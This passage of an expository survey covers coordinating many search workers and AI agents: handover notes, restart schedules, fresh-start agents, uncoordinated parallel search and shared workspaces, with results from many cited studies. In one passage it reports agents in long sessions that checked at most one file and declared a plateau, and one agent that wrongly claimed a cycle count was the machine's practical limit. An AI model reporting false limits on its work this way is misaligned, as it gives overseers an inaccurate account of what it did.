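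An experiment from Lille, published in 2019, separates passing on results from passing on explanations. Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in 14 chains of five people, with five attempts each, and everyone after the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. The average speed rose from 124 metres an hour to 146 over the five generations, close to the maximum of about 154. Participants' understanding didn't improve, though. When asked which of two wheels would be faster, they got 4.6 out of ten pairs right in the first generation and 4.5 in the last.

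In another 14 chains, each person could also pass on a written theory of the wheel. Speeds rose at about the same rate, but people who inherited a theory tried a narrower range of designs. A wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and whether the position of its centre of mass gives it a good start. Most people who inherited a usable theory were told about only one of these factors. Those told about distance from the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They came to understand that factor better than people who had inherited no theory, but understood the other one worse. In this task the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out, but on a problem with twenty relevant factors, understanding one better would hardly make up for ignoring the rest.

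The finding about understanding is disputed. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the task with 90 people in Gothenburg, in sessions of 20 to 35 minutes. Wheel speeds rose again, but the written theories also improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels were related to neither theory quality nor wheel speed, so Högberg and colleagues argue that the test measured the wrong skill, because people had practised building wheels, not comparing them. But every Gothenburg chain passed on theories, so the experiment can't show that the theories made the wheels faster. It also doesn't contradict the narrowing seen in Lille.

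This suggests that handover notes in a search should give the new worker the results, visibly separate from the explanation. The result "These two wheels took 26 and 25 seconds" leaves the worker more possibilities to explore than the advice "keep the weights close to the axle".

### When to give up on a run

Many search programs make random choices, so the same program may solve the same problem in a second or in a week. An unlucky early choice can send it into a huge region that holds no solution. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) defines run times as heavy-tailed if the chance that a run is still going falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When run times are heavy-tailed, a run that has already taken very long is more likely to be stuck than nearly done.

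As an extreme example, suppose 10% of runs finish in one minute and the rest take 1,000 minutes. Waiting for a run to finish takes about 900 minutes on average. Stopping each unfinished run after one minute and restarting with new random choices takes ten minutes on average. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarts shorten the expected time for all long-tailed run-time distributions that meet some mild conditions.

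The trouble is that somebody has to know the right cutoff. In the example, a cutoff of 30 seconds would mean that no run ever finished. In 1993 Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a sequence of run lengths that works without this knowledge:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

After every second run of a given length, the sequence has a run twice as long. If the unit is a minute, the first 15 runs take 32 minutes, with eight minutes each spent on runs of one, two, four and eight minutes. When the right cutoff is one minute, as in the example, the first ten runs take 16 minutes instead of ten. When the right cutoff is four minutes, only three of the runs in those 32 minutes are long enough, while someone who knew the cutoff could have made eight.

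*Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) explains that, in the worst case, the sequence's expected time exceeds that of the best possible strategy only by a logarithmic factor. It took about twice as long as the best fixed cutoff in *Grammatical Evolution with Restarts for Fast Fractal Generation* (2008), which also cites problems where the sequence was too slow to reach useful run lengths. The exact order isn't essential, so a worker can instead pick a run length of t minutes at random, with probability proportional to 1/t². This suits workers that don't know how many runs came before theirs.

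Restarts don't help every search. If the chance of finishing in the next minute never changes, restarting makes no difference. If every run needs an hour of groundwork, any cutoff shorter than that guarantees failure. Restarts of this kind also discard everything the run has found, whereas players in a relay keep it.

### Keeping only the best candidate

A compromise is to discard the worker and its history but keep its best result. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* with agents that improve a program step by step. An agent proposes a candidate, a verifier scores it, and the agent uses the score to decide what to try next. At set points the software discards every agent's session, along with all earlier candidates and their feedback, and starts new agents from the best program found so far.

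There were four tasks. Two came from programming contests: completing rectangles on a grid of dots, and visiting 40 squares of another grid in as few actions as possible. The other two were to speed up a program for a simulated processor and to improve a script that trains a small language model in five minutes. All agents used the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A run cost $20, or $40 for the processor task, and used one of three methods: a single agent spent the whole budget in one session, four agents shared it but worked separately, or a team of four shared it and started afresh three times. The table gives the average of each method's best results over three runs.

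| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with fresh starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles (thousands of points) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Grid route (points) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Processor program (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Training script (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Team members could also read one another's programs, so the table mixes the effects of forgetting and communication. A second experiment separates them. Tan and colleagues took runs of the rectangle task that had stalled after 30 proposals per agent and extended them by 30 more, either with the same agents continuing in their old sessions or with new agents starting from the best program.

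| Stalled run | Gain if agents continue | Cost | Gain after a fresh start | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

Starting afresh costs less because an agent in a long session rereads its history at every turn. The gains are less certain than the savings because the experiment covered one task with three repetitions, and the team's gain of 9.2% had a standard deviation of 6.9 points.

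In the logs, agents did less work per turn in long sessions. On the rectangle task, the team's edits shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the first fresh start, and the reasoning behind each proposal fell from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000. On the processor task, single agents produced no candidate in 532 of 763 turns, and those turns used two thirds of the money. In nearly all of them, the agent looked at one file at most and declared that it had reached a plateau. One agent said 1,710 cycles was the machine's practical limit but later got down to 1,644, and the team with fresh starts reached 1,077.

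New agents made large changes again. In the first ten proposals after the split, the median edit was 40 lines for new agents and 6 for those that continued. In one team, a new agent rewrote how the processor program reads its data. Its first attempt was slower than the old program and its second only matched it, but it then adopted a teammate's technique and made the largest improvement of the round. However, edits shrink again within each new session, and later fresh starts help less. On the rectangle task, the three fresh starts brought gains of 11.2%, 4.8% and 1.7%. Tan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to candidates getting close to the best possible score.

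Forgetting works on such tasks because a verifier can pick out the best candidate, and that candidate contains most of the progress. Someone debugging a program who has ruled out nine of ten possible causes has no such candidate. All their progress is in the record of what they ruled out, and a fresh start would destroy it. Liu's games are similar, since the rules an agent has inferred exist only in its memory and notes. Even so, the strongest model did slightly better when a new agent received the full record than when one agent played throughout, though the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. The record included what appeared on the screen and what the agents did, but not their reasoning.

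### Keeping the files and dropping the conversation

A new agent can also inherit all the files, including the earlier programs and test results, and lose only the conversation. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fork-and-Flush* on 13 research and engineering tasks. Their runs lasted from several hours to several days, so their workers live far longer than a ten-minute programmer. The search starts with four agents and keeps the one with the best score. After one third and two thirds of the budget, it makes four copies of the leading agent's files, gives each copy to an agent with an empty context, and continues with the agent that scores best.

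Each branch receives about 6% of the budget, so over three rounds more than half of the budget goes to branches that the search discards. The search still had the highest average score, 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 within each task, against 0.54 for the best of four separate runs and 0.47 for one long run with the same total budget. It had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks, and one long run did better on the other, a code-breaking task.

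Cai and colleagues also tested clearing the conversation and branching separately on 11 of the tasks. One long run scored 0.45. Clearing alone raised this to 0.55, branching alone gave 0.57, and the combination gave 0.71. The agents in the long runs condensed their conversations into summaries from time to time, but they still kept refining the same kind of solution.

Starting a new agent with an empty context doesn't guarantee a new idea. On a shape-packing task, three of the four new agents in one round carried on much as before. The fourth switched to a different approach, and its branch finished at 93.9, against a median of 84.6 for single long runs. Without several branches and a score to choose between them, the search would probably have continued with one of the other three.

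The two papers used different models and budgets, so they don't settle whether it is better to keep all the files or only the best program. The full set of files includes failed attempts, which can save a new worker from repeating them but can also lead it back to the same ideas. Both methods also start afresh on a schedule fixed in advance, because nobody has a reliable way to tell a stalled agent from one that is about to succeed. Luby's sequence was designed for that situation, but its guarantee assumes that every run starts from the same place, so it doesn't apply to runs that inherit the best candidate.

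## Duplicated effort among workers that do not talk

The simplest way to use many workers is to give them all the same problem, hide their attempts from each other, and stop when one attempt passes the verifier. Workers don't have to write or read notes, and a bad idea can't spread from one worker to another. If each worker succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k workers succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.05 and k = 20, that is 64%.

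A search is less likely to succeed when its workers think alike. Suppose the 20 workers fall into g groups, and everyone in a group makes the same attempt. The chance of success is then 1 − (1 − p)ᵍ, which is 23% for five groups of four. The average number of successful workers is still one, but successes come four at a time, and the search needs only one. To get back to 64% with groups of four, the organiser would need 80 workers.

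Real workers are similar to varying degrees. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of "effective channels" in a group by comparing the agents' written reasoning. The estimate is 1 if all agents write the same thing and equals the number of agents if their texts have nothing in common. On a set of science questions, it was 1.20 for identical agents and 1.52 for agents that differed in both model and persona (an instruction such as "you are a careful logician").

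When the agents voted on answers to seven sets of questions, two agents with different models and personas did as well as 16 identical ones. Matching those 16 took four agents if only their models differed, and eight if only their personas did. On the science questions, personas made the reasoning look more varied than different models did, but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for different models. Attempts can therefore read differently and still duplicate much of the same work. The exact ratios may not hold for a search with a verifier, because Yang and colleagues used small models that each answered once, and a vote needs more than one right answer.

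### Searching boxes without coordination

Even workers who choose independently duplicate one another's work. If 30 workers each pick one of 30 branches at random, the chance that nobody picks a given branch is (29/30)³⁰, or about 36%. On average, the workers cover about 19 branches and miss about 11. Covering 95% of the branches this way would take about 89 workers.

Workers should first try the branches that look best, since some usually look better than others. In *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015) worked out how much this kind of search slows down when workers cannot coordinate. Boxes stand in a row, the most important first, and an adversary hides a treasure in one of them. Each searcher opens one box per step. A lone searcher who opens the boxes in order finds a treasure in box x after x steps. If k searchers divide the boxes between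 them, they need about x/k steps, a speedup of k.

Searchers who can't coordinate all follow the same rule and differ only in their random choices. If they all opened the boxes in order, they would open the same box at every step and be no faster than one searcher. Choosing at random from a wide range of boxes reduces duplication but delays the important ones. The best rule widens the range steadily. Each searcher opens two random boxes among the first k + 1, then two among the first 2(k + 1), then two among the first 3(k + 1), and so on, skipping any box it has already opened.

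Suppose ten searchers are looking for a treasure in box 1,100. The range grows by 11 boxes every two steps, so it reaches the treasure after about 200 steps. One of the ten then opens the right box after another 164 steps, on average. The total is 364 steps, compared with 1,100 for a lone searcher and 110 for ten who coordinate.

For boxes far along the row, the speed-up is (k/4)(1 + 1/k)², and Fraigniaud and colleagues proved that no rule without coordination can do better. If each searcher has missed a given box with probability q, all k have missed it with probability qᵏ. After t steps, a searcher has opened at most t boxes, so its probabilities of having opened each box add up to at most t. They found the way of distributing this total over the boxes that minimises a weighted average of the search times, and even that is no faster than the rule above.

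This result is pessimistic because it assumes an adversary. *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (Korman and Rodeh, 2018) instead places the treasure at random and averages the speed-up over all boxes. The best possible average is k(k + 1)/(3k − 1).

| Searchers | Speed-up with coordination | Without, adversary places the treasure | Without, treasure placed at random |
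|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.03 | 3.79 |
| 100 | 100 | 25.5 | 33.8 |

If all boxes are equally likely and only the average time matters, the searchers lose even less. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, show that each searcher should choose at random among the boxes it has not opened, which takes about twice as long as a coordinated search.

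Searchers who choose boxes at random are slower than those with a fixed division, but their search can survive failures. With a fixed division, if one searcher crashes, nobody opens its boxes. Small differences between the searchers' lists also leave boxes unopened. Suppose two searchers take alternate boxes, but one has an extra box in its list. Everything after that box shifts by one place, so both searchers open the same boxes from there on and every second box stays shut. Random searchers tolerate such differences as long as their lists roughly agree. An organiser who expects up to three of ten searchers to crash can use the rule for seven, which still gives a speed-up of about 2.3.

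Korman and Rodeh also analyse a version for searchers that don't remember which boxes they have opened. In round t, each opens two random boxes among the first kt. For large groups this is almost as fast as the rule with memory, and it suits short-lived workers because a newcomer needs to know only the number of searchers and how long the search has been running. But the boxes must be ordered beforehand, which nobody can do in an exploration. The theorem also assumes that the searchers' random choices are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one language model.

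### Why copies of one model choose alike

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that ran on the same model and started at the same time to build a game together. Each agent was free to name its own branch of the shared code, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop", so the group produced at most 13 different names. If each agent had picked at random from a list of 30 names, the group would have produced about 19.

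Agents can choose similar projects as well as the same names, though choosing the same name doesn't mean they will write the same code. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to build something impressive, over half made either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

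Identical agents that have no way to divide the work do best by choosing evenly at random. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two agents drawing from the same probabilities over eight targets pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time, and less often if they share a favourite. The limit applies to every model and every temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. If each of 30 workers picks the same favourite branch with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks evenly among the other 29, they cover about 11 branches, compared with about 19 if they choose evenly among all 30.

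Yuan and colleagues gave two copies of a Qwen model ten steps to collect eight targets. If both went for the same target in the same step, neither got it. The pair collected all eight targets in only 41% of attempts. One agent was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower", but the labels didn't determine which agent should take which target. After a collision, both agents tended to change their choices in the same way and collide again.

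Asking each agent to predict the other's choice raised the success rate to 73%, though only about 30% of the predictions were right. Asking each to divide the targets and take the share that matched its label raised the rate to 99%. The division can follow any order that both agents can see, such as the order of the names. The agents' similarity helps here, because they work out the same division without communicating.

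Knowing that the other workers are copies isn't always enough to avoid duplicating their work. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves in single-round games without communication. Several of the smaller models did well when the players had to choose the same action, but came close to the worst possible result when they had to choose different ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in nearly all the two-player games. The researchers left these two out of the games with four or more players because of cost, and most of the smaller models did badly in those games.

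### Looking for the same flaws in two ways

Anthropic also compared agents assigned to different sections of code with a group that organised itself. Both looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The assigned agents worked independently. The 45 agents in the other group had identical instructions, a forum for coordinating and the freedom to look anywhere in the projects.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the 45 coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinating group therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. But the independent agents had been told to look in the core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the coordinating group found were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic judged that the two groups used a comparable number of tokens per flaw.

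Coordination therefore brought no clear saving in the code that both groups searched. The larger group gained mainly by searching where flaws were easiest to find. Its agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped. Anthropic would have needed a third group that could search anywhere but not talk to separate the effect of talking from that of choosing where to search.

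Together the two searches found 275 flaws, and only 12 turned up in both. Those 12 are more than half of what the independent agents found, but the larger group missed the other nine despite using four times as many tokens. Anthropic regards the two methods as largely complementary.

### When every agent meets the same bug

Sometimes the work itself leads every worker to the same problem. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, which translates C programs into instructions for a processor. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks in early 2026, so a session lasted less than three hours on average.

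At first the compiler failed many separate tests, and each agent could claim a different one by leaving a file in a shared folder. Once it passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. But the agents had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, as one huge program. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so running 16 agents was no better than running one.

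Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to make the work divisible again. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files weren't causing the problem. If it failed, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow down the fault. Different selections led the agents to different bugs, which they could fix at the same time. Later they also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

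The size of each selection affects how often agents find the same bug first. Suppose ten of the kernel's files trigger bugs. If each selection contains a tenth of all files, about 39% of selections contain exactly one of the ten, 35% contain none and 26% contain more than one. If each selection contains half of all files, 99% contain more than one, and many agents might again find the same bug first.

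This method needs something that can stand in for the unfinished parts. GCC could already do the whole job, but few searches have such a reference. Mathematicians do something similar when one of them assumes an unproved lemma and works on the next step while another tries to prove the lemma. If the lemma is false, the work that relied on it may be wasted.

### Spreading workers out from the start

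An organiser can also reduce duplication by changing what each worker is given at the start. If someone can list the pieces of work in advance, a fixed division is hard to improve on. Thirty workers assigned one branch of the search each cover all 30. If six of them drop out, the rest still cover 24, whereas 24 workers choosing at random would cover about 17. But the other six branches stay unexplored until somebody notices and reassigns them. A fixed division also keeps workers away from anything the organiser left off the list, as it did in Anthropic's search for flaws.

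Random assignment is useful when workers come and go unpredictably or when the list is too long to finish. The program that runs the workers should draw the random numbers, because copies of a model asked to pick "at random" may tend to make the same choices. Carlini let each agent run a random 1% or 10% of the compiler's tests to save time. Each agent kept the same sample throughout, so it could tell when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents and together covered all the files.

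When nobody can list the branches, each worker can start with a different hint. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on the correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five days when each began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

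More specific hints made things worse. When Claude generated a large pool of detailed ideas in advance, many were variations on a few methods, and many that sounded sensible didn't work. Agents with vague directions could run a small test and change their approach. But the nine agents worked for about 90 hours each and shared a forum, so those without directions may have converged partly because they read one another's findings.

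Another option is to use different models, but models from different companies can still make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different providers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. By the standard formula for averages, three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

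It is safer to measure how different the models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the outputs of 38 models by how well they compress together, since texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed as one. Pairs of models with fewer shared patterns were less likely to fail together, even after allowing for similarity of meaning and the models' ability. This is only indirect evidence about search, because two models can fail the same question after trying quite different approaches.

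All of these methods take effect before the workers start, so they can't help with work that appears halfway through, like the search for A in the DONALD + GERALD puzzle.

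## Shared workspaces: what workers write, read and claim

Workers can divide up work that appears during a search only if they can see what the others are doing. They can do this without talking to one another if they all read and write a common store while the search runs. Artificial intelligence researchers worked out this arrangement in the 1970s.

### The blackboard

Hearsay-II was a Carnegie Mellon University program for recognizing speech in noisy recordings. No single method was reliable enough, so its designers wrote a set of small specialist programs. One cut the sound into segments, another guessed words, and another used grammar to predict which words might come next. The specialists communicated only through a shared data structure called the blackboard, where each put its guesses, with ratings. Whenever another specialist could build on a new guess, that specialist's job joined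 a list, and a scheduler ran the most promising job next.

Suppose one specialist had identified the word "papers" with confidence, but none could identify the sound after it. The grammar specialist could then propose "by" and "about", and another specialist could compare both with the recording. Nobody had planned this step, which became useful only when "papers" appeared on the blackboard.

Workspaces for today's AI agents often drop the scheduler and let the agents choose their own work, but they usually keep the other parts: a log of findings, a list of tasks that workers can claim, a store of candidate solutions with their scores, and a rule for what happens when two workers write at once.

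### Claiming work and writing at the same time

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues built a shared workspace from ordinary files. Several copies of one model start together with the same instructions, no assigned roles and no manager. They share a log of findings, a list of ideas that the evidence counts against, a record of scores, and an empty file where they can write their own rules for avoiding collisions.

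Each agent first claims a numbered slot by trying to create a folder with that slot's name, such as "slot-2". Creating a folder is an atomic operation, meaning it either happens completely or fails, so if two agents try at the same moment, only one succeeds and the other moves on to slot 3. Writing names on a shared list wouldn't be safe, because two agents could both see that slot 2 is free before either has written anything. After claiming a slot, the agent writes down its intended approach and reads everyone else's. If an agent with a lower number has already chosen the same approach, the agent with the higher number must pick another.

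These agents stay until the run ends, so they never have to pass a slot to another agent. Ten-minute workers would need claims that expire, because otherwise a worker that stopped halfway through a task would permanently block the others from taking it.

The log is append-only, so agents can add lines but not replace them. Without this rule, one agent can overwrite another's result, as happened in an experiment in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026). Two agents with different sums to do both saved their answers as "eighth_term", and the second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. The agent that had written 52 looked it up, found 77, decided the stored value was wrong and submitted 52 anyway. An agent that hadn't kept its own answer in context might have submitted 77. Some files do have to change, such as the solution the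 whole team will submit. Park and colleagues use a lock for those files, so that only one agent can change them at a time.

Their instructions also cover when to adopt a teammate's approach. An agent should keep its own approach unless another has clearly beaten it with a measured and reproduced result, its own is blocked, or time is running out. Even if it adopts a teammate's approach, it should keep one real difference from it. If its best score hasn't improved in three attempts, it should switch to a different kind of approach, preferably one that no active teammate is using.

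### Teams against independent agents

Park and colleagues compared teams with the best result from independent agents. Their first test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games in which a player has to discover the rules, goal and controls over six to ten levels. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that rarely finishes a game, because newer models succeed too easily to leave much to measure.

| Agents | Games finished, average over 25 games |
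|---|---|
| 3 independent | 1.4% |
| 3 in a team | 4.6% |
| 13 independent | 4.7% |
| 5 independent | 2.2% |
| 5 in a team | 8.0% |
| 33 independent | 8.1% |

A team of three did about as well as 13 independent agents, and a team of five about as well as 33. The gain came from only a few games. In one, LP85, none of 64 independent agents finished, but teams of five did 65% of the time. In 21 of the 25 games, no team of five finished, though these teams often got further than independent agents did.

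In the teams, an agent that got too far ahead also had to stop playing until its teammates caught up, though it could still read and write notes. This meant slower agents still had moves left when a discovery arrived. Independent agents had no such pauses, so the experiment measures the combined effect of communication and pacing.

The other two main tests were closer to research. In one, agents wrote a program that packs up to 10,000 small shapes into a rectangle, and the score was the share of the rectangle filled. In the other, they looked for the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. In both, agents could have their work scored as often as they liked.

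| Task | Best independent agent | Best team | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, 3 hours, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.883 (60 agents) | 0.945 (20 teams of three) | 0.894 |
| Packing, up to 72 hours, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.891 (12 agents) | 0.910 (two teams of four) | 0.894 |
| Packing, up to 72 hours, Opus 4.6 | 0.893 (12 agents) | 0.922 (two teams of four) | 0.894 |
| Digit recogniser, 96 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 bytes (four agents) | 1,957 bytes (one team of four) | 2,461 bytes |

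These are the best runs of each kind, which suits a search for a record but shows little about how a typical team performs. The digit result comes from a single team. Still, the teams won in every row, and they never had more agents in total than the independent groups.

Teams started slowly, trailing for about an hour on the digit task and, in the games, until each independent agent had written roughly 400,000 tokens. To see what happens when agents never get past this stage, Park and colleagues cut each team member's moves to a fifth in LP85 and another game, so that five agents together had as many moves as one normally has. No team got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of the other game, and a single agent with the same total did better on both. A single agent with the full budgets of five agents was still no substitute for a team, since it never finished the second game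 and finished LP85 at most 10% of the time.

This is discouraging for very short sessions. An agent has to explore for a while before it has anything worth sharing, and five agents that each stop too early may have nothing to combine. But these agents all ran at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how a fresh agent would do if it inherited the log after the others had stopped.

### An idea that changed hands

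In the team that reached 0.945 on the packing task, the first programs placed each shape as low as possible. They stalled near 0.80 because this leaves enclosed gaps that no later shape can fill. One agent saw the problem and suggested placing each shape where it touches the most filled squares. Its own version was slow, and the score barely moved for about half an hour.

A second agent read the suggestion in the log and wrote its own version without looking at the first agent's code. This version was faster and raised the score to nearly 0.87. The agent then made the program compare every rotation and reflection of each shape, which took the score past 0.90. This was hard to do within the limit of two seconds per case, and other teams that considered the same search hit the time limit or kept the search too small. A third agent counted the walls of the rectangle as contact too, and further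 refinements brought the score to 0.945.

If the first agent had reported that maximising contact doesn't work, the second might have left the idea alone. Only one implementation had failed, and half an hour was not long enough to tell whether the idea itself was at fault. The best lone agent also tried the idea but didn't get as far in three hours.

On the digit task, one agent had a 1,993-byte program when the team's best was 1,970 bytes. The agent combined its own way of saving space with a teammate's final layer and reached 1,959 bytes, and the teammate then trimmed two more bytes. If the team had kept only its best program, as Tan and colleagues did at each fresh start, it would have lost the 1,993-byte program and the space-saving method in it.

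### Progress that others can check

Suppose a problem takes two steps. Alice needs one hour for the first and five for the second, while Bob needs four for the first and two for the second. Working separately, each takes six hours. If Alice can pass her finished first step to Bob, he completes the second two hours later, for a total of three hours. A team that shares partial results can therefore finish quickly as long as someone is quick at each step, even if nobody is quick at every step.

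Park and colleagues turn this into a simple model. A problem has m steps, and the time one agent takes to complete each step is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1/λ hours. If k agents share every step as soon as one of them completes it, they need m/(kλ) hours on average. With ten steps averaging one hour each for a single agent, a team of five that shares its steps has a 99.5% chance of finishing within four hours. The chance that at least one of five independent agents does so is about 4%.

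The model assumes that sharing has no overhead and that agents still search in different ways afterwards. If the five agents behave like two because they all copied the same ideas, the team's chance of finishing in time drops from 99.5% to 28%. If the problem has only one checkable step, the agents have nothing to pass on and the team has no advantage.

That may explain a test in which communication didn't help. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 command-line tasks, and its official checker runs only after the agents have stopped. While working, the agents can test some requirements but often not the whole solution. Teams of two completed 60.7% of the tasks, compared with 62.4% for the better of two independent attempts and 52.5% for a single attempt. With only two trials per task, the gap between 60.7% and 62.4% means little. Each team also submitted only one result, while the independent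 agents had two chances to be right.

### Who decides what is worth storing

When every worker reads the whole log, the amount of reading grows with the team. Several systems let workers see short entries and open the full record only when they need it.

*AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) connects agents through a "hub". When an agent has filled a set amount of context, a separate model writes a short note on what the agent established, tried and ruled out. The note replaces that stretch of work in the agent's context, and the hub keeps the original. Other agents can see the note. If one of them needs more detail, it specifies which stretches to consult and what it needs to know, and the hub reads the originals and writes an answer. Working from the originals avoids the worst loss in a chain of handovers, which occurs when each worker summarises the previous worker's summary.

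Hu and colleagues' system, using two agents based on a Qwen model, answered 50% of a sample of questions from BrowseComp, a test that requires long chains of web searches. One agent alone answered 36%, and two systems in which a central agent handed out the work answered about 45%. However, each agent in Hu and colleagues' system could take 150 steps, while the searching agents in the two centrally managed systems could take only 100. Hu and colleagues also did not compare their system with two agents working independently.

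The team-size experiment tested one, two, three, five and eight agents. The average agent became more accurate as the team grew, but the improvement levelled off at about five. Agents in larger teams searched the web less and consulted the hub more. Accuracy also varied with how many tokens agents worked through between the hub's notes. It was highest, at 58%, with 32,000 tokens, compared with 47.5% at 16,000, 50% at 64,000 and 36% at 128,000. Hu and colleagues suggest that short intervals cut off evidence before it makes sense, and that long ones make it hard to find among stale material.

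An accurate note can still mislead an agent. One question asked for a historic building that met eight conditions, including a rare clue about the father of someone who had helped to preserve it. An agent's notes correctly recorded that a prison farm in Texas failed several conditions but was the only place found so far that matched the clue about the father. The agent later asked for other places "similar to the Gieseke clue", using the family's name, and found none. It then settled on the prison farm with 65% confidence, but the correct answer was Fort Henry. Hu and colleagues propose a separate field that marks a candidate as ruled out and stops agents from submitting it.

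Another approach is to control what enters the store. In *Learning to Share*, Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) ran three teams of agents in parallel on the same task, for at most 30 steps each. After each step, a small model decided whether to save the result for the other teams. Training rewarded it for saving results that an agent later used in a successful run, and penalised it for saving too much. The table shows results with GPT-5.1 on two sets of practical research tasks.

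| What the teams share | AssistantBench score | Average time | GAIA score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 23 min | 47.9% | 17 min |
| Every step | 23.0% | 13 min | 44.2% | 16 min |
| Steps chosen by an untrained model | 25.7% | 14 min | 45.8% | 14 min |
| Steps chosen by the trained model | 26.7% | 15 min | 49.1% | 13 min |

Sharing saved time in every case. Its effect on accuracy is less certain, because the trained filter's lead over no sharing on GAIA is about two tasks out of 165. The trained filter admitted 84.9% of steps, while the untrained model admitted 44.4% and did worse, so a smaller store wasn't better in itself.

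Any such filter relies on a guess about what others will need later. *Ask on Demand* (2026) describes a method that waits until an agent has a question. The agent states what it needs, what it already knows and which decision depends on the answer, and a small model approves or rejects the request. If it approves, the software searches the other agents' records, picks the agent with the most relevant passage and has a model write an answer from that agent's record, with excerpts as evidence. The other agent doesn't have to stop working. It wouldn't have to be running either, so a worker could still be a useful source after its session ends.

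To train the model that approves requests, the researchers restored a team to the moment of a request and reran it many times from there, half with an answer and half without. They labelled a request as worthwhile if the answer raised the team's final score, or left the score unchanged and saved computation. They also tested simplified versions of the two earlier systems, without training their components. The table gives results for three agents with a Qwen model on AppWorld, where agents work across several apps, and WebShop, where they look for products.

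| How agents share | AppWorld tasks completed | WebShop purchases fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 53.9% | 42.5% |
| At regular intervals | 54.7% | 42.7% |
| Filtered store | 54.4% | 43.5% |
| Notes and a hub | 59.7% | 43.2% |
| Requests on demand | 62.8% | 45.5% |

Approving every request for help lowered the AppWorld result from 62.8% to 56.7%, so agents often asked for help that didn't benefit them. The advantage over independent agents on AppWorld persisted with five, seven and nine agents. The advantage was smaller on WebShop, where nine independent agents made a slightly higher number of correct purchases.

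### Workers who never write, or look only once

All these methods assume that workers will use the workspace. Abrahamsson and colleagues tested what workers do when they aren't told it is shared. Four agents each received a short calculation and a store, which the instructions described as a place for intermediate results without mentioning other agents. Two of the agents needed each other's results. For example, one knew a number whose digits add up to 34, the other knew a number whose digits add up to 39, and both had to submit the product. Each agent could take at most 20 steps, and in one run described in detail, all four finished within three minutes.

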